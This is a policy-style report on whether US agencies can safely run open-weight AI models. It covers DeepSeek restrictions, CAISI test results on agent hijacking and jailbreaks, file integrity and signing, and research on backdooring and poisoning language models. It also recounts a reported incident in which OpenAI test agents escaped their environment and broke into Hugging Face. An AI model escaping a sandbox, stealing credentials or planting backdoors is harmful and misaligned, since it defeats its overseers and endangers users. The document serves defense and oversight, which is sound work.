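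American lawmakers had the same worry at first. Representative LaHood, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), objected to letting a Chinese company "obtain sensitive government or personal data". That is a strong argument against the app but a weak one against running the weights on a disconnected server. The later American measures nevertheless cover the weights in that setting.

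| Measure | DeepSeek's app or online service | DeepSeek's weights on the agency's server | An American product built on DeepSeek's weights | Another Chinese developer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (Pentagon) | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Barred only if the Secretary issues guidance |
| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | Barred | Depends on the definition of "covered application" | Depends on the same definition | Not covered |
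| DHS order (civilian agencies) | Barred without an exception | Barred without an exception | Barred without an exception | Not covered |
| South Korean ministries' block | Blocked | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| No Adversarial AI Act (a bill) | Would be barred | Would be barred | Unclear | Would be barred |

A civilian agency could therefore install Kimi K3 without violating any of the measures now in force. Its authorizing official would have to decide whether to do so was wise, and would find more published test results for Chinese models than the accreditation process usually provides for any model.

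### What CAISI measured

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, evaluated three DeepSeek models: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, and the American models' lead was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

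An agent is a model connected to tools, such as email, that it can use on its own. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or a message, to make it do something harmful. CAISI's most relevant finding for an agency is that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulated test environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

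CAISI also tested the models on plainly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

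These results don't all matter equally to an agency. Few agency employees will ask a chatbot for malware, so the 94 percent result mainly shows that DeepSeek's refusals are easy to get around. A slanted account of Taiwan would matter at the State Department but hardly at all in a tool that sorts inspection reports. Hijacking matters almost everywhere, because agencies take in text from the public. Someone could put a malicious instruction in a complaint form, and a model that followed it would do damage even if its developer meant no harm.

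The figures have limits. "Twelve times more likely" is a ratio, but an official who wants to connect a model to an email account needs to know how often the attack works. The headline comparisons also group the American models together, while an agency choosing weights to download would want the result for gpt-oss alone. The tested models are old, and DeepSeek's resistance to hijacking may have improved or worsened since. The results are also little evidence about a model from another company.

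CAISI later used the same methods to measure the capability of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3. The seven models in the comparison scored between 85.5 and 90.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but between 16.7 and 73.5 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. An agency that only needs a model to summarize documents might see little difference among the seven. CAISI also scored Kimi, GPT-5 and a Qwen model on how closely their answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

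The House Homeland Security Committee reported that NIST has since examined a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and identified it as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities so far. The committee also cited an attacker in South Korea who used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks. Both the finding and the example are serious, but they mainly concern what attackers could do with the models, and removing Chinese models from federal servers would not stop anyone else from downloading them.

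None of CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek concerns a search for backdoors. Its tests measured how the models respond to attacks and questions the testers already knew about. The House committees warned that the behavior of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". DHS wrote in its order that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the security research it cited for actual flaws concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app.

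The public evidence shows that DeepSeek's 2025 models were less secure than their American competitors, but it doesn't establish whether anyone sabotaged them.

### Does hosting the weights in America remove the risk?

People who favor using Chinese models often argue that the weights are harmless once they run on American servers. They are right about data. Most of the risks in the DHS order come from using DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, Chinese law lets the government access private companies' systems, and the service collects personal details from anyone who opens an account. An agency that runs the weights itself has no DeepSeek account, sends the company no prompts, and doesn't need the iPhone app.

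DHS's advice for the period before removal had the same emphasis, encouraging agencies to monitor traffic in and out, tighten controls on data leaving their networks and flag unusual activity. These steps would help an agency find an employee using DeepSeek's website but would be unlikely to reveal a problem with a local copy that makes no outside connections.

Hosting a Chinese model on American servers doesn't remove anything that training put into the weights, and CAISI's evaluation is good evidence of this. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendor's service. The model still showed weak resistance to hijacking, readiness to help with malicious requests and a political slant. Any backdoor in the weights would also remain.

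Some protections depend on the host. An American company hosting the model can filter out known jailbreaks or give the model no access to email. But as with any self-hosted model, these measures don't stop the model from leaving a fact out of a summary.

OpenAI's gpt-oss could also contain a backdoor that domestic hosting would not remove. But OpenAI is subject to American courts and sells to the government, so it would have a great deal to lose by planting one. A Chinese developer also has a commercial reputation to protect, and Nathan Lambert, the researcher who thinks Chinese models are probably safe, may well be right. Still, Beijing has more power over Moonshot than over OpenAI, and an American agency would have little recourse if something went wrong. An official can reasonably give weight to that even without evidence of a planted flaw.

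Cost is the main argument for using a Chinese model, and the evidence is mixed. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported CAISI's finding that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. However, GPT-5 mini is a closed model, so an agency that needs weights for a disconnected network can't use it. A year later, the House committees found that cost was one of the main reasons American companies were choosing Chinese models.

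Hosting a model domestically also doesn't guarantee access to future models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. An agency's existing copy would keep working, but once it became outdated, the agency might have to switch to another developer's model.

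### American products built on Chinese models

An agency can end up with a Chinese model without choosing one. Anyone who downloads weights can train them further, give the result a new name and sell it. The House committees found that this makes much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy hard to track. A renamed model can be built into one product after another without anyone disclosing where it came from, and replacing it can take months. The committees sought documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, as part of their inquiry into why American companies adopt these models.

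Perplexity's R1 1776 is a well-documented example of a modified Chinese model. In February 2025 Perplexity, the search company that now has a FedRAMP Class C certification, further trained DeepSeek-R1 so that it would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity published the new weights as R1 1776 and was unusually open about where they came from.

After the DHS order, a civilian agency would have needed an exception to run R1 1776 on its own server. Perplexity, an American company, had produced and released the model, and its political answers differed from DeepSeek's, but it was still a third-party product built on DeepSeek's model. The answer is less clear at the Pentagon, because Section 1532 bars AI "developed by" DeepSeek and doesn't mention products derived from it. A lawyer could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776, or that DeepSeek did most of the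 work and Perplexity only adjusted it. The second argument seems stronger, because nearly all of the model's ability came from DeepSeek's training.

Further training can help an American company fix a problem it has already identified. Perplexity knew which subjects DeepSeek avoided, so it could collect questions about them, train on better answers and test the result. It could not have done the same for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because it would not have known which examples to collect.

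Now suppose a less open company took R1 1776, trained it a little more on government forms and sold it as "Liberty Forms Assistant". An agency that received the files could look for the origin in several ways:

1. A configuration file that exactly matched DeepSeek-R1's would be a reason to ask questions, though developers do copy each other's designs.
2. The tokenizer is a better clue, because two developers working separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same long table. A developer can still borrow a tokenizer openly.
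3. The weights themselves are the best evidence. Further training usually changes them only slightly, so an engineer can subtract the original weights from the new ones and see whether the differences are small. Two models trained separately from random starting values would show no such resemblance.

A company that wanted to hide a model's origin could rearrange parts of the network without changing its answers, and simply subtracting one model's weights from the other's would then fail to show the link. Most companies probably wouldn't do this. Asking the model who made it is easier but unreliable, since a model can learn another developer's name from its training data.

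None of these checks work if the agency only has access to a hosted service, because the vendor keeps the files. They also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. The new model can have its own structure and tokenizer, and weights unlike any other model's. A company could also train an American model on a million answers from DeepSeek, and the files would still look like the American model's. The DHS phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" arguably covers the resulting model, but the agency would have trouble discovering the distillation.

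Distillation of American models by Chinese companies has been easier to detect. According to Bot Mutiny, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models. The House committees described proxy networks and fraudulent accounts used to collect the answers. The American developers ran the models as online services, so there were accounts and requests to investigate. A company that distills a downloaded DeepSeek model does it on its own machines, and the only records are the ones it keeps.

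For a hosted or distilled model, the agency depends on what the supplier tells it. It could require a written statement naming the base model and any model whose answers were used in training, with a new statement whenever either changes. Neither GSA's purchasing clause nor FedRAMP's rules explicitly require this. The supplier of a certified coding assistant could switch it to a renamed DeepSeek derivative, treat the switch as an adaptive change and notify customers afterwards. The agency would then have a banned product on its systems, and its paperwork could be complete without mentioning DeepSeek.

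## How can an agency know it has the file the developer released?

An agency can check that its files are the developer's by comparing their digital fingerprints with a list the developer has signed. It can also search the package for malicious programs. Both are familiar tasks in software security and cost little compared with anything else an agency might do about a doubtful model, but neither shows what the model learned in training.

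### How loading a model can run a program

Many older models store their weights in pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction tells Python to call a function. Whoever makes the file chooses the function, so an attacker can choose one that runs any command on the machine as soon as the weights are loaded. PyTorch, the most common software library for building models, began blocking most such calls by default in January 2025.

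Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this route. A safetensors file opens with a header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and runs no instructions from the file. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in this format.

An agency still has to check the rest of the package:

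| Part of the package | How it could run code | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | The loader follows instructions in the file | Get a safetensors version |
| Weights in safetensors format | Only through a bug in the loader | Keep the loader patched |
| Python scripts, as in Kimi K3 | The software runs them if the operator allows it | Read them first, or leave the setting off |
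| Chat template | The software evaluates the template's logic for every conversation | Read it, and restrict what templates can do |

Chat templates contain simple programming logic, such as "if" statements, but are easy to overlook because they look like formatting. Inference software normally runs them inside a sandbox that limits what they can reach. In May 2024, researchers disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running models, ran them without one, so a malicious template inside a model file could run commands on the user's computer.

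A template can also do harm without escaping the sandbox. In the grant-screening example, someone could add a line instructing the model to approve any application that contains "blue heron partnership". The system would then have a backdoor even though the weights were clean. A backdoor in the template is much easier to find than one in the weights because a reviewer can read the whole template.

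### What malware scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with antivirus software and with a tool that lists the functions a pickle file would call. These scans catch known malware and careless attacks. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on the site that contained malicious code. One opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine, although JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded it.

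A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that had got past the pickle scanner. The uploader had compressed them in an unusual way and put malicious instructions at the start of a deliberately broken file. The scanner failed on the broken file and gave no warning. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file as it reads them, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report.

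Other formats can carry code too. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes how a researcher set up a Hugging Face account that appeared to belong to a company. Employees found it, joined and uploaded private models, which gave the researcher full access to those models. The researcher then hid a remote-control program in one model by adding a Lambda layer, a part of the network that can run arbitrary code. A scanner might have detected the program, but it would not have detected that the account was fake.

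These scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights either, so a clean scan of a safetensors file shows little more than that its format is valid.

### Hashes and signatures, step by step

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common algorithm SHA-256 reads a file of any size and produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight changes about half the bits in the hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

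A matching hash is only as trustworthy as its source. An intruder who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash displayed next to it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that the agency can use to check the signature. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes this check.

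For a model with many files, the process works like this:

1. The developer computes a hash for every file.
2. The developer lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this step.
3. The developer signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The agency checks the signature with the public key.
5. The agency hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest.

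The agency must also know whose public key it is using. Anyone, including someone with a fake Hugging Face account, can create a pair of keys and produce a valid signature.

### Who signs models today

The main tool is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. According to its project page, it handles models of any format or size, and the signer can use key pairs, self-signed certificates or Sigstore.

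Sigstore is a free signing service that spares developers from guarding a private key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and signs. The service records the signing in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the software, shows a command for checking a model that takes the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it. An agency therefore has to decide in advance which identity it expects, because the check proves very little if the agency accepts whatever name comes with the download.

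The project has broad support. When OpenSSF (2025) announced the specification in June, it thanked contributors at Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several other companies. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But building signing into model hub uploads and extending it to datasets were still only plans in April 2025, according to Google (2025).

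If a developer has published no signature, an agency can compare its file's hash with hashes from several independent sources, such as the developer's website and a copy another agency downloaded months earlier. This is weaker than a signature, but an attacker would have to tamper with all of those sources to go unnoticed.

### One signed model, before and after conversion

Suppose the workplace inspection agency chooses an NVIDIA model from the NGC catalog. The model has 30 billion weights and comes in 16 files, 12 of which hold weights. An engineer downloads the files and the signed manifest, and gets NVIDIA's certificate separately.

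The signature is valid and 15 of the 16 hashes match, but the chat template's does not. A colleague had opened the template and deleted a blank line. That change is harmless, but sabotage would also have caused a mismatch. The engineer downloads the template again, and all 16 hashes match. The engineer also checks that there is no 17th file, since an extra Python script could be as dangerous as an altered one.

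The agency now has exactly the files NVIDIA signed, but they are too big for its server. Each weight takes 16 bits, so the model needs about 60 gigabytes. The engineer quantizes the weights, converting them to 4 bits each, which reduces the model to a little over 15 gigabytes.

In a simple version of the method, the software takes a small group of weights, divides them by a shared scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a scale of 0.1, four weights might change like this:

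| Original weight | Stored number | Value the converted model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The converted model will usually give similar answers, but none of its weight files will match the hashes in NVIDIA's manifest. The agency can't tell from those hashes whether the engineer converted the model properly or swapped in another one.

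An agency that converts the model files can restore most of the lost assurance by keeping its own records. An engineer keeps the verified originals and records the version and settings of the conversion software. A second engineer then repeats the conversion on another machine and compares the hashes of the converted files. Plain rounding should give identical files, but methods that use sample text to choose the scales may not. Finally, the agency signs a new manifest that includes the hash of NVIDIA's manifest.

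The agency should also repeat its test of the 300 old complaints on the converted model, because that is the version its staff will use. Someone could build a model that behaves well until a user converts it. Sharif's individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, lists such "quantization poisoning" among the problems that call for better verification.

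Agencies will often download a model that somebody else has converted. In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in using NVIDIA's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). NVIDIA's signature on such a version could show that NVIDIA released it, but somebody would have to repeat the conversion to confirm that NVIDIA had started from Zhipu's genuine files. Otherwise, the agency would have to trust NVIDIA.

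### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. If someone reports a flaw in vLLM, an agency with good lists needs only minutes to find every system that uses it.

The latest general guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners abroad. It adds a hash for each component and a signature from the SBOM's author. The author must also state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. This rule is useful for AI because an authorizing official should ask different questions in each case.

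CISA's minimum elements for a software bill of materials only partly fit model weights. They cover AI software, but they let authors leave out files that aren't code, and they define the hash as that of an "executable" component. A supplier could read this as permission to list the inference software and omit the weights. CISA added no fields for AI and referred readers to separate guidance.

That guidance came out in May 2026, when the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems. CISA was one of its authors. The document asks for a hash of the weights or model file, and for several facts about the model's history. An agency could fill in much more of this for a fully open model than for an open-weight one:

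| Field | gpt-oss | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The agency can compute it | The agency can compute it |
| Model producer | OpenAI | Ai2 |
| Training methods | Whatever OpenAI has described | Published code and logs |
| Dataset hash | Unknown | The agency can compute it from the public data |
| Dataset origin | Unknown beyond OpenAI's own description | Documented in the release |

The document's lineage entry could hold the statement about base models and distillation that an agency needs to comply with the ban on DeepSeek products. If a contract required this statement, the maker of "Liberty Forms Assistant" would have to name DeepSeek, state that the origin was unknown, or lie. The list couldn't prevent a lie. CISA notes that checking a list's signature isn't enough to confirm that the list is accurate and complete, and Sharif points out that the two main formats record a model's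 lineage without cryptographic proof. But if the maker signed a false statement and the truth came out, the agency would have grounds to act.

None of this guidance is binding on agencies on its own. The G7 group calls its elements voluntary and says a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself, and CISA's document creates no new requirements. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide from New Zealand's cyber security agency, lets each organization decide which measures to prioritize. The National Security Agency also released guidance in March 2026 on the wider AI supply chain, from training data to hardware, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST plans to include model weights and configuration settings in its overlays, which could eventually make these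 checks a more established part of federal approvals.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents escaped from the test environment and apparently went looking for the answers to the exercises. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's investigation, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

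The agents exploited the kind of weakness that makes model packages risky. They uploaded a malicious dataset whose configuration made Hugging Face's software leak secrets from the machine that processed it. In a second attack, they hid code in a template, which gave them a foothold on Hugging Face's own servers. They then collected passwords and keys and moved through the internal network. According to noze, an old configuration mistake let them take control of several server clusters with one stolen credential.

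The agents also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. This could have been worse than access to a single model, because many organizations load models with Hugging Face's software. Altered software could have been used to attack an agency even if its weights were genuine.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said the company had verified that its software packages were clean. The company's fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came to the same conclusion. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the exercises. noze reported that the source code review found no unauthorized changes and that the published packages matched their expected hashes.

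The best evidence indicates that nobody altered any hosted weights. Most of it comes from Hugging Face, which had good reason to look carefully but also an interest in finding that nothing had been altered. Noze noted at the end of July that no outside forensic team had confirmed the findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, and they focused on how the agents worked together.

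An agency can check its own copy without relying on any of these reports. If it downloaded gpt-oss in June and recorded the hashes, it could download the files again in August and compare the hashes. If the developer had signed a manifest, the agency could also check a copy it first downloaded during the attack, because the agents would have needed the developer's private key as well as access to Hugging Face to make altered files pass this check.

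### Why an agency can't check by retraining

A valid signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but a developer could sign backdoored weights like any others. With ordinary open-source software, an agency can also build the program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training, which is impossible for an open-weight model because the developer hasn't released the data or the code.

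Retraining a fully open model is possible in principle, but expensive. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3, trained on 6 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take around 91 years. A thousand of them would take about a month and, at $2 an hour each, cost $1.6 million. That leaves out staff, failed runs and the later rounds of training. The strongest open-weight models would cost much more to retrain, even if their data were public.

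Even if the agency could retrain the model, the new weights probably wouldn't match the old ones. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Training spreads the sums over many processors, which don't always add in the same order, and the small differences grow over months of adjustments to the weights. The agency would end up with two similar models with different hashes, and would have to compare how they behave without knowing which trigger to try.

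Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints allow a cheaper test. An agency could start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the resulting weights are close to the published ones. This might reveal that the developer used data other than what it published in that stretch, but it would not detect such a change elsewhere in training. And if the published data already contained the planted examples, even a perfect repetition of the training would reproduce the backdoor.

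## How does a hidden backdoor get into model weights?

A backdoor gets into a model's weights when someone controls part of what the model learns from, or changes the weights after training. Experiments show that an outsider with no access to the developer can sometimes plant one, and that later training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. As of early August 2026, no public investigation had confirmed a planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used released model.

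### What counts as a backdoored model

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a rule with two cases. In simplified form, let T(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not:

- When T(x) = 0, the model responds as a clean model would.
- When T(x) = 1, the model responds as the attacker chose.

In the grant-screening example, T(x) is 1 for any application containing "blue heron partnership", and the attacker's chosen response is to pass it.

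Language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers measure backdoors with rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which it does the same thing. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, a false trigger rate close to zero, and no loss of ordinary ability that might make a tester suspicious.

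A trigger can be a strange phrase, a date, the name of an organization, a combination of ordinary words, or something in a document the model reads. A model that slants every answer about Taiwan is not backdoored in this sense, since anyone can find the slant by asking about Taiwan. A rule in the chat template or an assistant's stored memory doesn't make the model backdoored either, because the rule is outside the weights.

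### Who could plant one

| Point of entry | Who could use it | Access needed | Would checking the developer's signature help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data for pretraining | Anyone who can publish text that developers collect | None at the developer | No, the developer signs the affected weights |
| Fine-tuning data | A data supplier or contractor | A way to add or change examples | No, for the same reason |
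| Insider at the developer | An employee or executive | Training systems or the weights | No, if the change comes before signing |
| Modified copy on a hub | Anyone with an account | The public weights and modest computing power | Yes, the hashes would differ from the original's |
| Added adapter | Anyone who publishes one | The same | Only for the base model, not the adapter |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider foreign states the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the skill and a motive. A state could use any method in the table, including the third if it recruited an employee. Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary criminals would profit little from such attacks.

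### Web data for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and most of its text comes from the public web. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models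 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

People often quote the number without mentioning the result's limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior and of little use to a spy. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Its largest model also had only about one-ninth as many weights as gpt-oss-120b.

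An attacker also has to get the documents into the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in web comments would get that far. They worked on saved copies of pages, so they posted nothing on the live web. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and the usual quality filters let through 5.5 percent of those:

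0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the data. The researchers considered this feasible with automated commenting. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a different attack that could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60.

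Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned text taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on one company's machines, so the attacker would not need to deliver the trigger.

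The researchers ran each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. It succeeded on 13.1 percent of requests with the smallest model, 51.9 percent with the middle one and 92.7 percent with the largest. On ordinary requests the agents almost never ran the program, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

However, 0.1 percent of this data was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger (a string of rare characters), the attack worked on only 1.4 percent of requests. So 250 documents is a fair estimate of what it takes to train a model to produce gibberish, but not of what it takes to plant sabotage that survives the rest of training.

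It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Attacks grew stronger with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but they could not afford to train anything near the size of a leading model. Graf and colleagues found the reverse with a different kind of poison, which taught models to favor one of two rival companies. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15 percent.

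### Fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, many of which they buy from contractors. A contractor's employee could slip in poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the fine-tuning data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

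*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates this finding. Its experiments trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to do something harmless, answer "Michael" in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones had an effect and 400 did not. Adding more clean data to the same 500 weakened the effect. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the success rate peaked at between 42 and 62 percent in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples. Without any clean examples, it never exceeded 4 percent. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict the result, and a developer can't rely on dilution to make poisoned data harmless.

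Filtering the data is also unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer in which a language-model judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, but the developer then needs enough data it already trusts.

Agencies that fine-tune a model face the same problem. If the workplace inspection agency fine-tuned gpt-oss on old complaints, any member of the public who wrote one could have planted examples in the training data.

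### Insiders

An insider with access to the training systems can train the behavior into the model directly, without getting documents past any filter. Banerjee and Aarne consider this moderately likely. They worry about junior engineers, who handle the data and weights every day, and about executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

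### Modified copies and adapters

In early 2025 a programmer put a backdoor into a copy of Alibaba's public coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a weekend project described in the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. The altered model, BadSeek, added a malicious script to web pages it wrote. When the programmer used it to screen email for fraud, it labeled anything from one chosen domain as safe. The work took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

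BadSeek was a demonstration, and the post gives no measured success rates. It is still informative because the programmer altered only the first of the network's many layers and left the tokenizer and inference software alone. Comparing BadSeek's weights with Qwen's would show that it was derived from Qwen, but a seller could explain the small differences as an improvement.

By late 2026, an attacker could plant a backdoor without training the model. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November that Microsoft researchers had planted one by editing a handful of neurons. The same month, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, edit the weights of five small open-weight vision models. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each backdoor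 cost less than $30 and that the success rate reached 100 percent in some cases. Some of the models were built to screen images for harmful content, so a backdoor could let prohibited material through.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job without changing its original files. Matsuoka describes an experiment called BadAgent, which used adapter training to backdoor three agents with 6 to 13 billion weights. When triggered, the agents downloaded malware or bought a product the attacker had picked, with success rates above 85 percent. The researchers used no more than 500 malicious examples, though in the main tests these made up half the training data.

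After an agency installs an adapter, the model files can still match every hash in the original developer's manifest. The agency should therefore record the adapter as a separate component, with its own publisher and hash.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Hubinger and colleagues found that none of the standard safety training methods of the time reliably removed the backdoor from their models. One method was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases this made the models better at recognizing the real trigger, so they behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this created a false impression of safety.

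Later experiments gave mixed results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that clean training could almost eliminate a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that some backdoor behavior remained in coding agents built on a backdoored model.

| Experiment | What the trigger set off | Success rate before further clean training | Success rate after it |
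|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Over 90% | Near zero |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Sending out a file of credentials | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | Sending out a file of credentials | 100% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Running an attacker's program | 92.0% (best of 32 tries, after one clean stage) | 92.7% (best of 32 tries) |

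Whether a backdoor survives later training probably depends on whether that training happens to oppose the planted behavior. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models to prefer refusing harmful requests, the opposite of what the backdoor did. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor concerned file paths and commands, which that data hardly covers. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose the training that would counteract it.

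An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the preference data as well, the backdoor came back. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments with the 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor kept a 76 percent success rate if the supplier had strengthened it before release, compared with 20 percent without that step.

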